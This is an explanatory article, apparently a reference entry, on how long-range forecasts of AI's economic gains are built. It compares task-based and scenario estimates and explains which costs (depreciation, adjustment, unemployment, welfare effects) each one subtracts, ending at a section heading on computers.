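# Gross and net gains in long-range forecasts of AI's economic effects

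## How long-range forecasts of AI's economic gains are made

Forecasts of the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how much more an economy will produce because firms and workers use the technology. Banks, consultancies, official bodies and university economists have published many such estimates since 2023, and most look about ten years ahead. The estimates differ enormously in size and, less visibly, in which costs of obtaining the gains they include. Firms lose working time while they change their methods. They also pay for new processes, data and training, and for computing equipment that soon loses its value. Some workers lose their jobs and have to find others, and data centres use a great deal of electricity. A gross gain is the benefit that a forecast attributes to AI before some or all of these costs are subtracted. A net gain is what remains after subtracting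 the costs that the forecaster names. Forecasters seldom label their estimates as gross or net, so readers have to work out which they are from how they were made.

### Output, productivity and the path without AI

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces, minus the inputs that producers buy from one another. A bakery that sells bread for $100 and buys flour and power for $40 adds $60 to GDP. GDP does not subtract the wear on the bakery's oven, and this omission matters for AI because it runs on expensive machines.

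Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rises when workers find better methods or get more machines to work with. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it separates the effect of better methods from that of more machines. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth by taking the growth of output and subtracting the growth of labour and of capital, each weighted by its share of national income. For example, if labour earns 60 percent of income and capital 40 percent, and output grows by 3 percent while hours grow by 1 percent and the capital stock by 2 percent, TFP has grown by 3 − 0.6 − 0.8 = 1.6 percent. A forecast of TFP is normally smaller than a forecast of GDP built on the same assumptions, because firms that become more productive tend to install more capital, which also produces output. The need to pay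 for that extra capital is a good reason to keep the two measures apart.

AI can raise the level of output once, or it can raise the growth rate of output indefinitely. If an economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, and AI lifts growth to 2.7 percent for ten years, output ends up about 7 percent higher than it would have been. If the extra growth then stops, the gap stays at 7 percent. If it continues, the gap reaches 15 percent after twenty years and 23 percent after thirty. Output is the same in both cases for the first decade, and a forecast in "percentage points a year" may mean either.

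*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) recounts that electrification and computers mostly gave economies a one-time gain. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel say that whether AI does the same depends on the kind of work it takes over. In their view, automating the production of goods and services raises growth only until the whole economy has adopted AI, while helping to produce new ideas raises growth permanently. They call the size of the permanent effect difficult to quantify and leave it out of their estimates.

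All these gains are calculated relative to a no-AI path, the course the forecaster assumes the economy would have taken without AI. In the example above, output grows by about 31 percent over the decade, compared with 22 percent on the no-AI path. Statistical offices cannot measure the no-AI path, even afterwards.

### The task-based formula

The method that many later forecasters borrowed comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), divides the work of the economy into tasks and applies Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting from 1978. If an activity makes up 5 percent of GDP and its cost falls by 10 percent, the theorem gives an economy-wide productivity gain of 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent, because the economy can now produce what it did before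 with that much less labour and capital. The result is accurate only for fairly small changes in an efficient economy. Its attraction is that it takes a forecaster from studies of single tasks to a national total by multiplying four numbers:

TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks on which AI is profitable × saving in labour cost × labour's share of total cost

A task is exposed if AI could perform it or greatly shorten it. Acemoglu puts exposed tasks at 20 percent of GDP, and assumes that within ten years firms will find AI profitable on 23 percent of them. AI then affects 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks and cuts labour costs on them by 27 percent. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of these tasks and capital makes up the rest, so their total cost falls by 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a total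 gain in total factor productivity (TFP) of 0.66 percent over ten years.

Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with different inputs. In their central case, AI affects 0.60 × 0.50 = 30 percent of tasks and lowers the total cost of those tasks by 0.40 × 0.57 = 22.8 percent. Multiplying the two percentages gives a gain of 6.8 percent over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, shows the two sets of inputs side by side.

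| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks on which AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of total cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

On a logarithmic scale, which lets the ratios be added, exposure accounts for nearly half of this tenfold gap and the profitable share for another third. The two exposure figures measure slightly different things. The lower comes from a study of which tasks large language models could speed up, with each task weighted by its share of GDP. The higher comes from a study that started from human abilities and did not compute a share of GDP. Aghion and Bunel assume that the GDP share would be similar.

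The estimates of labour-cost savings come from three trials published in 2023. AI assistance raised the productivity of customer-service workers by 14 percent in the first month and about 25 percent later, that of analysts by 40 percent, and that of programmers by 55.8 percent. Acemoglu averages the 14 and 40 percent figures to get 27 percent, leaving out the programming trial because its task was so narrow. Aghion and Bunel average all three trials, using the later figure for customer service, and get 40 percent.

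*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) shows how far this one input can move the total. It reports experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers, projects continued improvement in the models, and arrives at an average productivity effect of 175.1 percent. Multiplying that by an exposed share of 19.9 percent and a labour share of 57 percent gives about 20 percent over ten years, thirty times Acemoglu's result. The calculation omits the share of tasks on which AI is profitable. A productivity gain is also larger than the resulting cost saving. Someone who becomes 175 percent more productive needs 64 percent less time for a given job, and no cost can fall by more than 100 percent. The gap is smaller for Aghion and Bunel's 40 percent, which as a rise in output per hour would cut labour per unit of output by 29 percent.

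Acemoglu expects the trials to overstate the gains, because they covered work that is easy to learn and has a clear measure of success, whereas much of what AI might do later depends heavily on context. He lowers his estimate to less than 0.53 percent to allow for these harder tasks.

### Where the cost of the AI enters

The exposed share reflects a judgement about what the technology could do, without accounting for cost. A task counts as exposed even if the system needed to perform it would cost more than the worker.

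The profitable share, 23 percent, does take cost into account. It comes from a study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, by Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Beyond AI Exposure*, compared the cost of a vision system with the wages of the people who now do the work. According to *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings summary by members of the same team, the comparison also takes in the accuracy that the job demands and the firm's decision whether to adopt. At the costs of the time, automation would have been profitable for tasks that made up 23 percent of the wages US businesses spend on vision tasks. Acemoglu applied this percentage to AI in general and to a date ten years later.

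Aghion and Bunel object to both steps. They argue that holding the share at 23 percent assumes AI will get no cheaper in a decade, and that language models may have quite different economics from cameras on a production line. Their own figure of 50 percent comes from the cost projections of Svanberg and colleagues and assumes that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year. If costs fell by 50 percent a year, the share would reach about 80 percent. Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the vision study, drew a more cautious conclusion from the same work. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy reports his view that even if costs fell by 20 percent a year, it would take decades before vision tasks in general became economic for firms to automate. The two readings are compatible if half the tasks become economic to automate within ten years and the rest follow slowly.

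Later work by the MIT group makes the 23 percent starting point less certain. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) let firms automate part of a task rather than only all or none of it. They find that automation by a single firm is cost-effective for only about 11 percent of the pay exposed to computer vision, but for far more if one system serves the whole economy. Vendors sell language models as a service to many customers, which is closer to the second case, so a figure for systems built by single firms is probably too low for them. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, records that forecasters at the International Monetary Fund and the Penn Wharton Budget Model also use the 23 percent figure, so several apparently separate forecasts rely on one estimate about computer vision.

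The profitable share measures how many tasks are worth doing with AI, but not how much each one saves. Suppose a system costs $90,000 a year and replaces $100,000 of wages. The task counts as profitable, and the firm saves $10,000. The formula needs this net saving, because Hulten's theorem concerns the fall in total cost. But the third input, the 27 or 40 percent, comes from trials of how much more workers got done. It is a saving in labour before subtracting the cost of the subscription, the computing and the staff time spent learning to use the tool.

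Multiplying by the labour share does not account for the cost of AI. It scales the saving down because labour is only part of what a task costs, but it treats the other part, capital, as unchanged, even though spending on AI equipment would appear there. With the inputs used by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel, the formula therefore leaves out tasks on which AI would lose money but counts the full labour saving on the others. If, for illustration, AI cost a quarter of the labour it saved, Acemoglu's forecast would fall from 0.66 percent to 0.5 percent, and Aghion and Bunel's from 6.8 percent to 5.1 percent. Any such cost would lower both forecasts in the same proportion, so the second would still be about ten times the first.

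Aghion and Bunel also tried a method that does not use task-level inputs. They looked at how much labour productivity growth rose in earlier technological waves. In Europe, it rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent in 1921–1932, as factories electrified. In the United States, it rose from 1.4 percent in 1984–1995 to 2.2 percent in 1996–2007, with computers and the internet. If AI matches these waves, it adds between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. These figures come from actual output, so they are already net of any production firms lost to disruption during the years of faster growth. However, Aghion and Bunel put the delay between the invention of electric power and its productivity gains at about thirty years, and the comparison does not count what factories spent on false starts in that time.

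### A full scenario model

Multiplying four numbers gives a total but doesn't explain how an economy would reach it. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe such a path for the United States from 2026 to 2030. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic.

The forecast starts from a formula close to Acemoglu's. In the middle of its three scenarios, AI affects 30 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030, and people use it in 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, where an instance is a single performance, such as the review of one contract. People therefore use AI in 12 percent of all instances. It makes each of them 57 percent more productive, or 0.45 in logarithms. Labour earns 60 percent of income, so TFP rises by roughly 0.60 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3.2 percent.

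The model then simulates how firms and workers respond. In some instances AI helps a worker, and in others it replaces the worker with capital. In the middle scenario, three quarters of instances are replacements. Replacement creates demand for capital, which the economy can meet only at a higher price. The capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in the rent that capital earns. The model has only one capital good, so it treats data centres, warehouses and lorries as identical, and all capital wears out at 5 percent a year.

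Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups, and AI affects only the tasks of the roughly 62 percent who hold cognitive jobs in management, the professions, sales and offices. As demand for their work falls, their wages adjust slowly, and firms lay some of them off. Those laid off produce nothing while they look for other work, and someone who has spent years in software does not easily become an electrician. AI also speeds up research, but by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger even in the most dramatic scenario. Korinek and colleagues assume that new ideas get harder to find, so a one-time increase in research effort raises the level of technology in the long run but not its growth rate. They differ from Aghion and Bunel on this point.

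| United States at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per instance | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP above the no-AI path | 0 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
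| Capital stock above the no-AI path | 0 | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario raises GDP by 1.6 percent, or about ten months of ordinary growth. Its TFP gain of 0.7 percent nearly matches Acemoglu's but arrives in six years instead of ten. Capital accounts for most of the difference between the scenario's GDP and TFP gains.

The growth-accounting rule given earlier can be used to break down the 8.3 percent gain in GDP in the substantial scenario. TFP adds about 3 points and the larger capital stock adds between 5 and 6, while higher unemployment subtracts about half a point. Most of the gain therefore comes from equipment and buildings that somebody first had to finance. Without AI, the capital stock in the model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so the extra 13.8 percent of capital is worth roughly half a year's GDP. In the extreme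 scenario, the extra capital is worth nearly two years' GDP and has to be in place by 2030.

The results are sensitive to how readily capital becomes available. When Korinek and colleagues change their assumption from scarce to unlimited capital, the GDP gain rises from 6.4 to 10.0 percent in the substantial scenario and from 21.3 to 43.3 percent in the extreme one.

These figures already account for some costs. People without work add nothing to GDP, so the model's gains are net of the output that the unemployed would have produced. In the extreme scenario, GDP would be 36.6 percent above the no-AI path if wages adjusted at once, compared with 32.4 percent with slow wage adjustment and mass layoffs. In principle, the model also treats AI's own cost better than the simple formula does, because Korinek and colleagues define the gain from an automated task as the fall in its whole cost, including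 the rent on the capital that performs it. However, they take the size of the gain from field trials and leading firms, including the customer-service trial that Acemoglu used. They call these gains "all-in", but a trial that measures workers' output does not by itself show that the gains account for the whole cost.

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios or present them as predictions. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion to the technical paper, lists objections from economists who reviewed a draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. The model stops at 2030, largely because it does not include robots, and few economists would want to project physical work much further without them. It is a medium-range model and cannot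 settle how much AI will add to the economy by 2040. It is useful for longer forecasts because it accounts for capital, annual depreciation and unemployment separately, so readers can see which costs have been subtracted and which have not.

Most forecasts give the reader much less information. Cunningham's table of published estimates runs from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year to about 30, from a model in which AI automates most work within two decades. Some estimates refer to TFP, some to labour productivity and some to GDP. A 1 percent gain may also represent quite different amounts of benefit depending on what the forecaster has subtracted.

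## What gross and net mean: output, net output and welfare

Economists can measure the benefit of AI at five points, from the time a worker saves on a task to the wellbeing of the whole population, and each gives a different figure. In a hypothetical example, an insurer in a small country gives its claims staff an AI system that runs in a local data centre, and a trial finds that it saves them time worth $100 million a year in wages.

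Saved time becomes output only if someone uses it to produce something. Suppose the staff spend a fifth of it on longer breaks and the rest on services that customers buy for $80 million. A local power station burns $15 million of imported gas to supply the data centre. GDP excludes purchased inputs such as the gas, so it rises by $65 million. The data centre's equipment also loses $20 million in value each year through wear and obsolescence. Net domestic product (NDP) is GDP less this loss, called depreciation, so it rises by $45 million.

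GDP and NDP cover everything produced inside a country, whoever owns it. National income subtracts what foreign owners earn there and adds what residents earn abroad. If a foreign company owns the data centre and earns a $10 million profit from it, the country's net income rises by $35 million. This adjustment is zero for the world as a whole, but it matters for a country that hosts foreign-owned data centres.

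Welfare means how well off people are, whether or not money changes hands. It includes the longer breaks, which are worth $20 million if the staff value their time at their wage. It also includes external costs, which fall on people other than those who cause them, such as the $5 million of harm from the power station's smoke. The total welfare gain is $50 million, more than the rise in national income. In this total, a dollar lost by a dismissed clerk counts the same as a dollar gained by a shareholder. An economist who rejects that has to choose weights for different people.

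| Measure | Change from the row above | Gain in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the task | – | $100 million |
| GDP | Less $20 million of time spent on breaks and $15 million of imported gas | $65 million |
| NDP | Less $20 million of depreciation | $45 million |
| Net national income | Less $10 million of profit going abroad | $35 million |
| Welfare | Plus $20 million for the breaks, less $5 million of harm from smoke | $50 million |

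Something similar to these longer breaks happens in real workplaces. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed a representative sample of Korean workers and found that 51.8 percent used generative AI for work and that it cut working time by 3.8 percent. Yet the correlation between the time workers saved and the change in their output was close to zero, because they took most of the gain as leisure on the job. That leisure is a real benefit, but GDP does not include it, so a forecaster who converted the saved hours directly into production would overstate the gain in GDP. Employers may raise their targets once they notice the saved time.

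### The case for each kind of output

Net product is the amount people can consume without running down their capital, which is the basic argument for preferring it to gross product as a measure of how well an economy is doing. An economy that stops replacing its worn-out machines can consume more this year but less later, much like a household that sells its furniture to pay for dinners.

Weitzman (1976), in *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy*, turned the argument into a theorem. His net product is consumption plus net investment, which is investment less depreciation. Let W be the value today of all future consumption, discounted at an interest rate r. In a year this wealth yields r × W. People consume part of the yield, and the rest adds to their wealth. In the model, capital is the only source of future consumption, so the addition to wealth is the same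 thing as net investment:

r × W = consumption + net investment = net product

If the interest rate is 5 percent and net product is $1 trillion, W is $20 trillion, which is also the present value of consuming $1 trillion every year for ever. Net product therefore summarises the whole future path of consumption in a number that statisticians can measure in one year. Gross product does not, because part of it replaces worn-out machines and is never consumed.

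The proof needs strong assumptions: markets are competitive, the interest rate is constant, wellbeing is proportional to consumption, and what an economy can produce depends only on its capital, not on the date. The last assumption fits AI badly. If methods improve every year without anyone recording an investment, people will be able to consume more in future than NDP implies, and NDP will understate their welfare. A forecast of net output therefore avoids counting depreciation as a gain, but can still miss gains from unrecorded improvements in methods.

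Dasgupta (2008), in *The Welfare Economic Theory of Green National Accounts*, rejects net product as an index of welfare. He argues that the claim that it measures welfare is false on some interpretations and raises deep estimation problems on others. He would instead use comprehensive wealth, the value to society of all of an economy's capital assets. But he also says that national accounts should certainly include depreciation, so his dispute with Weitzman's followers is not a reason to ignore it.

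An economist who wants to know how much a factory can make from given workers and machines has to count everything it makes, including the goods that will replace worn-out equipment, so gross output is the right measure for that purpose. Charles Hulten, whose theorem underlies the task-based formula, argues that gross product is correct for estimating the structure of production, that net product is correct for measuring how growth affects welfare, and that the two are complements (Hulten 1992). Hulten and Schreyer (2010), in *GDP, Technical Change, and the Measurement of Net Income*, later combined them in one framework, with productivity measured on gross output and income measured after depreciation. A forecast of TFP built on gross output is therefore sound as a forecast of productivity, but it does not measure how much better off people will be.

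The choice between GDP and NDP matters more the faster depreciation grows relative to output. Suppose GDP is $120 billion and depreciation is $20 billion, which leaves an NDP of $100 billion. If GDP grows by 2 percent and depreciation by 5 percent, NDP grows by only 1.4 percent. If GDP and depreciation grow at the same rate, NDP does too, and the choice does not affect the growth forecast. The Bank of England working paper *Productivity versus welfare* (2002) examined a time when firms were moving towards shorter-lived assets, as they are now with AI chips. It accepts GDP as the measure of output but recommends a version of NDP, based on Weitzman's, for measuring welfare. In the United States in the 1990s, the two measures grew at similar rates. Short-lived equipment alone therefore does not guarantee a large gap between them, and the scale of spending on it has to be checked separately for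 AI.

Official statisticians have moved towards net measures. The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts (2024), which coordinates the world standard for such statistics, recommended naming growth in NDP as the "conceptually preferred measure of economic growth", for use alongside GDP growth. Its recommendations fed into the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025*. Net measures are hard to estimate because nobody observes depreciation directly, and a United Nations guidance note that argues for them also reviews these difficulties. Specialists have sometimes disagreed even about what they are trying to estimate. Bos (1990), in *Net versus Gross National Income*, a paper from the Dutch statistical office, records that comments on his work revealed "a fundamental disagreement" about the concept. Estimates of a chip's depreciation depend largely on its assumed lifetime,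 since the chip may be worth little in four years or still be useful in seven.

### Five cases

The easiest way to misapply these definitions is to take a published gain and subtract every cost that comes to mind, because some of those costs have already been subtracted.

If a data centre sells households $100 million of computing and buys $30 million of electricity, its value added is $70 million. If the power company spends $12 million of that $30 million on imported fuel, its value added is $18 million. Together they add $88 million to GDP, which is the value of the computing less the imported fuel. Subtracting the electricity bill from this total would deduct the fuel twice and treat the power company's wages and profits as a loss. The bill does need to be subtracted from an estimate based on time saved on a task, because that estimate does not yet include the cost of power. Damage from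 emissions belongs only in a measure of welfare.

A chip that costs $40,000 and is obsolete in four years counts as investment in GDP. If it comes from abroad, the import cancels the investment, and GDP in the year of purchase does not change. NDP then subtracts the chip's decline in value, which is $10,000 a year if it loses value evenly. An analyst can subtract the purchase price or the depreciation, but subtracting both counts the chip's cost twice.

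The same error is less obvious with TFP. Growth accounting weights capital by its share of income, which includes the earnings that firms need to replace worn-out equipment, so a TFP gain calculated this way is already net of depreciation. Depreciation still has to be subtracted from a GDP gain that comes partly from a larger capital stock. It also has to be subtracted from the results of the task-based formula as applied by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel, because they used the saving in labour before the cost of the AI.

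Whether to subtract the output lost when AI puts people out of work depends on what the forecaster assumed. Suppose a claims clerk who earned $60,000 loses her job to an AI system and finds another after a year. The insurer handles as many claims as before, so GDP does not fall when she leaves. It also does not rise by the $60,000 or so that she would have produced in a new job that year, which is the gain that was forecast. A forecaster who assumes that everyone finds work at once should subtract that output, but a model that includes unemployment, such as the one by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, already excludes it.

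The missing output should be deducted only once, because her lost wages are part of the same loss. If she receives $25,000 in unemployment benefit, taxpayers bear that part of the loss in her place. Adding the missing output, the lost wages and the benefit would give $145,000 for a loss of about $60,000. In a measure of welfare, her distress and any harm to her health add to the loss, and whatever she gains from a year of free time reduces it.

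How security spending enters GDP depends on who buys it. When a bank pays $10 million for protection against AI-written phishing messages, statisticians treat the payment as an input. They subtract it from the bank's value added and count it in the security firm's, so the spending itself adds nothing to GDP. GDP is lower, however, because the specialists who guard the bank are no longer producing something else. (If the bank buys software that lasts for years, the purchase counts as investment, and the cost is recorded later as depreciation.) But when a household buys identity protection or a government enlarges its cyber-defence agency, the spending counts as final and GDP rises, although people are at best as safe as they were before the attacks. A measure of welfare has to subtract that spending. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* makes the same point about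 accidents, pollution and natural disasters, which can all raise GDP through repairs and clean-up.

GDP accounts record the cost of running a free chatbot but not its direct benefit to users. The vendor's value added falls by the amount it spends on electricity to answer questions, and statisticians record no sale because the user pays nothing. Advertising brings in some recorded revenue, but that reflects what advertisers pay for attention, and they subtract it as an input of their own. The chatbot's help raises GDP only if it raises the output of somebody's paid work. Anyone who adds a separate estimate of users' gains to GDP therefore has to leave out gains at work, which would otherwise be counted twice.

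| Case | What GDP records | What NDP or national income adds | What only welfare records | Where double counting arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre's electricity bill | Subtracts it as an input | Nothing further | Damage from emissions | Taking the bill off a GDP gain |
| Chip obsolete in four years | Counts the purchase as investment and ignores the loss of value | NDP subtracts depreciation; national income also subtracts profits of foreign owners | Nothing further | Subtracting price and depreciation, or subtracting depreciation from a TFP gain that already charges for capital |
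| Worker jobless for a year | Lacks the output of a new job | Nothing further | Distress and ill health, less the value of free time | Adding lost wages or benefits to lost output |
| Security against AI-enabled attacks | Subtracts firms' spending; counts households' and governments' spending as output | NDP subtracts depreciation of lasting software | Spending by households and governments that only restores safety | Taking firms' spending off a GDP gain |
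| Free chatbot | Subtracts the vendor's inputs and records no sale | NDP subtracts depreciation of the vendor's chips | Users' benefit outside paid work | Adding benefits at work to GDP |

### Products that raise GDP and lower welfare

Spending on defence against attacks is wasteful only because someone attacks. Acemoglu argues that AI will also create harmful products that people willingly pay for, such as tools for manipulating people online. In an illustrative calculation, he supposes that AI-driven social media, digital advertising, and attack and defence in computer security could add as much as 2 percent to GDP, and estimates that they would reduce welfare by 0.72 percent.

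The second figure depends on a study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues of students who used TikTok or Instagram. On average, a student would have needed to be paid about $53 to leave the platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. But students would have paid about $19 to have everyone leave, themselves included, because they used the platforms partly because others did. Acemoglu treats the $53 as what such a product adds to GDP and the $19 as the harm it does, so products that add 2 percent to GDP cause a loss of 2 × 19/53, or 0.72 percent.

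On his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen (2024) points out that the paper has no empirical argument that most new AI goods would be bad for welfare. He also doubts that the trap, in which people use a product because their friends do but wish it didn't exist, applies to goods like image generators, which many people simply find fun. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that Acemoglu gives no reason to expect harmful new tasks to outweigh useful ones. The essay treats it as telling that he quantifies only the harmful tasks, though neither kind enters his final productivity estimate.

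Both objections give good reason to doubt the size of the figure. A ratio from two social networks is weak evidence about AI products in general. The 2 percent measures revenue, and the addition to GDP would be smaller because firms buy most digital advertising and much computer security as inputs. The objections do less to weaken the underlying point that a sale doesn't prove a benefit when one person's purchase makes another worse off.

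Using AI can waste effort without directly harming anyone. An opinion column in the Gulf Times, *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, describes two law firms that both use language models to search every precedent. Neither gains a lasting advantage, and their clients pay for the arms race. The same happens when rival marketing departments use AI to improve their messages. The columnist expects no rise in GDP from this competition, which is consistent with how GDP is counted when the client is a business. A forecast built from tasks, however, would count all faster work by lawyers as a gain.

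### Benefits that GDP leaves out

The omitted benefits are at least as easy to document. One is consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what it costs them. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated it for chatbots in the United States. They asked each respondent whether they would give up all such tools for one month in exchange for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount traces out a demand curve, and the area under it gives the average value of access.

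In March 2026, the average value per user was $124.50 a month, based on 1,908 usable responses, up from $98 in July 2025. For 115 million adult users, that comes to $172 billion a year, compared with $116 billion the previous summer. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab estimates that the total reached $183 billion in July 2026. All the growth after March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly. The latest total is close to 0.6 percent of US GDP. Acemoglu forecast a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, so on these estimates consumers already receive a benefit outside GDP roughly as large as the one he expected within it.

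But individual valuations vary widely. Half of users would have given up their chatbots in March for about $11 a month, and if everyone valued them at that amount, the total would be $16 billion. About 12 percent refused even $500. Valued at $500 each, these people account for $60 of the $124.50 average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cap valuations at $500, so the true average may be higher. But the respondents never had to give anything up, and people often name different sums when the choice is real.

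Of the respondents, 48.6 percent also used AI for work, and they tended to value it more. Part of the $172 billion may therefore overlap with output that GDP already includes. Subscription fees don't cause such an overlap, because a person who gives up a paid chatbot also stops paying for it, so the sum they ask for is net of the fee.

The estimate also leaves out most costs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that it is not a full welfare analysis and omits effects such as digital addiction and lost expertise. In slides on an earlier estimate, Collis compared $97 billion of consumer benefit in 2024 with about $7 billion of US revenue and concluded that consumers received 93 percent of the gains. That share counts all of the vendors' revenue as gain, without subtracting what they spend on chips, staff and power. The survey question is also limited to what one person would need to be paid to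 stop using chatbots while everyone else continues, which connects it to Acemoglu's case. The students in the social media study gave a high figure when asked the same kind of question, but they still wanted the platforms gone. Chatbots are less social products, so the same result seems less likely for them, but only a question about everyone giving them up together could rule it out.

Time saved at home is another benefit that GDP does not count. UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business* summarises research that followed the browsing histories of more than 200,000 US households before and after the launch of ChatGPT. According to Stanford University (2026), households using generative AI became 76 to 176 percent more efficient at digital chores such as job hunting and planning travel, which cuts the time for a given chore by 43 to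 64 percent. The researchers could see which pages people visited but not how well the chores were done, so they inferred the gain from changes in how households spent their time online. Much of the time saved went to leisure, which GDP does not count either.

PwC's *The $330 billion opportunity* (2026) estimates that AI could unlock up to $330 billion a year in value for US households. It was produced with Meta, which has its own AI assistant to promote. The report assumes that AI cuts the time spent on the household activities it supports by 18 to 42 percent, and states that the total is not a direct contribution to GDP. Adding this estimate of potential value to the Stanford survey results, which cover current use, would count some of the same benefit twice, because people value chatbots partly for the time they save at home.

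Spending figures also miss part of the gain from AI because prices are falling. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates total US AI production, including both the training and the use of models, and adjusts it for quality using the prices vendors charge for access. By this measure, output has grown by more than 2,000 percent a year. Spending has grown far more slowly because the price of a given level of capability has fallen almost as fast as the quantity has risen. Even the adjusted figure measures capability rather than the benefit to users, who are not twenty times better off with twenty times as much AI.

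Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, expects AI's share of the economy to shrink if AI succeeds. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), she notes that an hour of good reading light took three hours of work to pay for in the mid-nineteenth century and under half a second by the late twentieth. Electricity generation now makes up about 2 percent of UK GDP. A *Gulf Times* columnist gives a more extreme example, a drug that gives everyone a century of perfect health but would add almost nothing to world GDP because automated factories make it for almost nothing. That is true of the drug's share of spending, but growth figures would capture a little more of the benefit, because statisticians record a fall in the price of an existing product as a rise in real output, in proportion to what people spend on it. They can't do this when a product is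 new and has no earlier price, or when it is free and has no spending to use as a weight.

Forecasters have rarely discussed consumer surplus. In Cunningham's list of fourteen forecasts of AI and growth, the entry on consumer surplus is "not discussed" for thirteen. The entry for the exception, Acemoglu's forecast, refers to his tasks with negative social value.

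## Adjustment costs: what firms lose while they change over

A firm that changes how it works usually produces less for a while than it could have. Managers redesign jobs instead of supervising them, staff work slowly with unfamiliar tools, and machines stand idle during installation. Economists call the lost output an adjustment cost. Suppose a parcel company shuts a sorting hall for two days to connect an AI routing system. The sorting lost in those two days is an adjustment cost and leaves the company with no lasting asset. The company also spends money correcting its address records, but it will use those for years, so that spending is a complementary investment. Training has elements of both, because staff produce nothing during the class but keep the skill. Anyone who counts the skill as an asset should not also count the hours as a pure loss.

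GDP counts only what firms actually produce, so it is already lower by the amount of any adjustment costs. When a forecaster calculates a GDP gain from faster tasks, the calculation leaves out these costs unless the forecaster subtracts them separately.

### Why fast adoption costs more

The standard model subtracts the disruption from what the firm could otherwise have made:

output = F(K, L) − C(I, K)

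F(K, L) is what the firm could produce with its capital K and labour L if it changed nothing. I is the year's investment in new equipment and systems, and C is the output the firm loses by installing them. Economists usually assume that C rises faster than investment, so doubling the investment more than doubles the loss. A firm's most experienced people can handle one small change in their spare hours, but five changes at once would take up time they need to keep the business running.

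A common formula for adjustment costs is C = (c/2) × (I/K)² × K, where C is the output lost in a year, I is that year's investment, K is the firm's capital, and a larger c means more disruption. If c is 2, a firm with $100 million of capital that installs $20 million of AI systems in one year loses (20/100)² × 100, or $4 million of output. If it installs $10 million a year for two years, it loses $1 million each year, or $2 million in total. The slower schedule reduces the lost output per dollar of systems from 20 cents to 10 cents.

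If the full $20 million of systems adds $3 million a year to output, starting the year after installation, a slower schedule also gives up some of that gain. The table leaves out interest and keeps K at $100 million.

| Schedule | Output lost to disruption | Output forgone by waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $4.0 million | – | $4.0 million |
| Two years | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | $3.5 million |
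| Four years | $1.0 million | $4.5 million | $5.5 million |

The firm does best to take two years over the change. Under this formula, the loss from disruption is inversely proportional to the time taken, so making the same changes in five years instead of ten doubles the adjustment cost in a forecast. This result depends on the assumed shape of C. If a changeover means closing the plant for a week no matter how much the firm installs, one big change is cheaper than several small ones. Economists favour the rising-cost version partly because it is easy to work with.

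Adjustment costs also lower output for as long as they last, but they slow its growth only while they are rising as a share of output. If they climb from nothing to 2 percent of output over ten years, they reduce annual growth by about 0.2 percentage points during that period. If they then stay at 2 percent, output remains lower than it could be but grows at its normal rate. When they fall, output temporarily grows faster.

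### The precedent of computers

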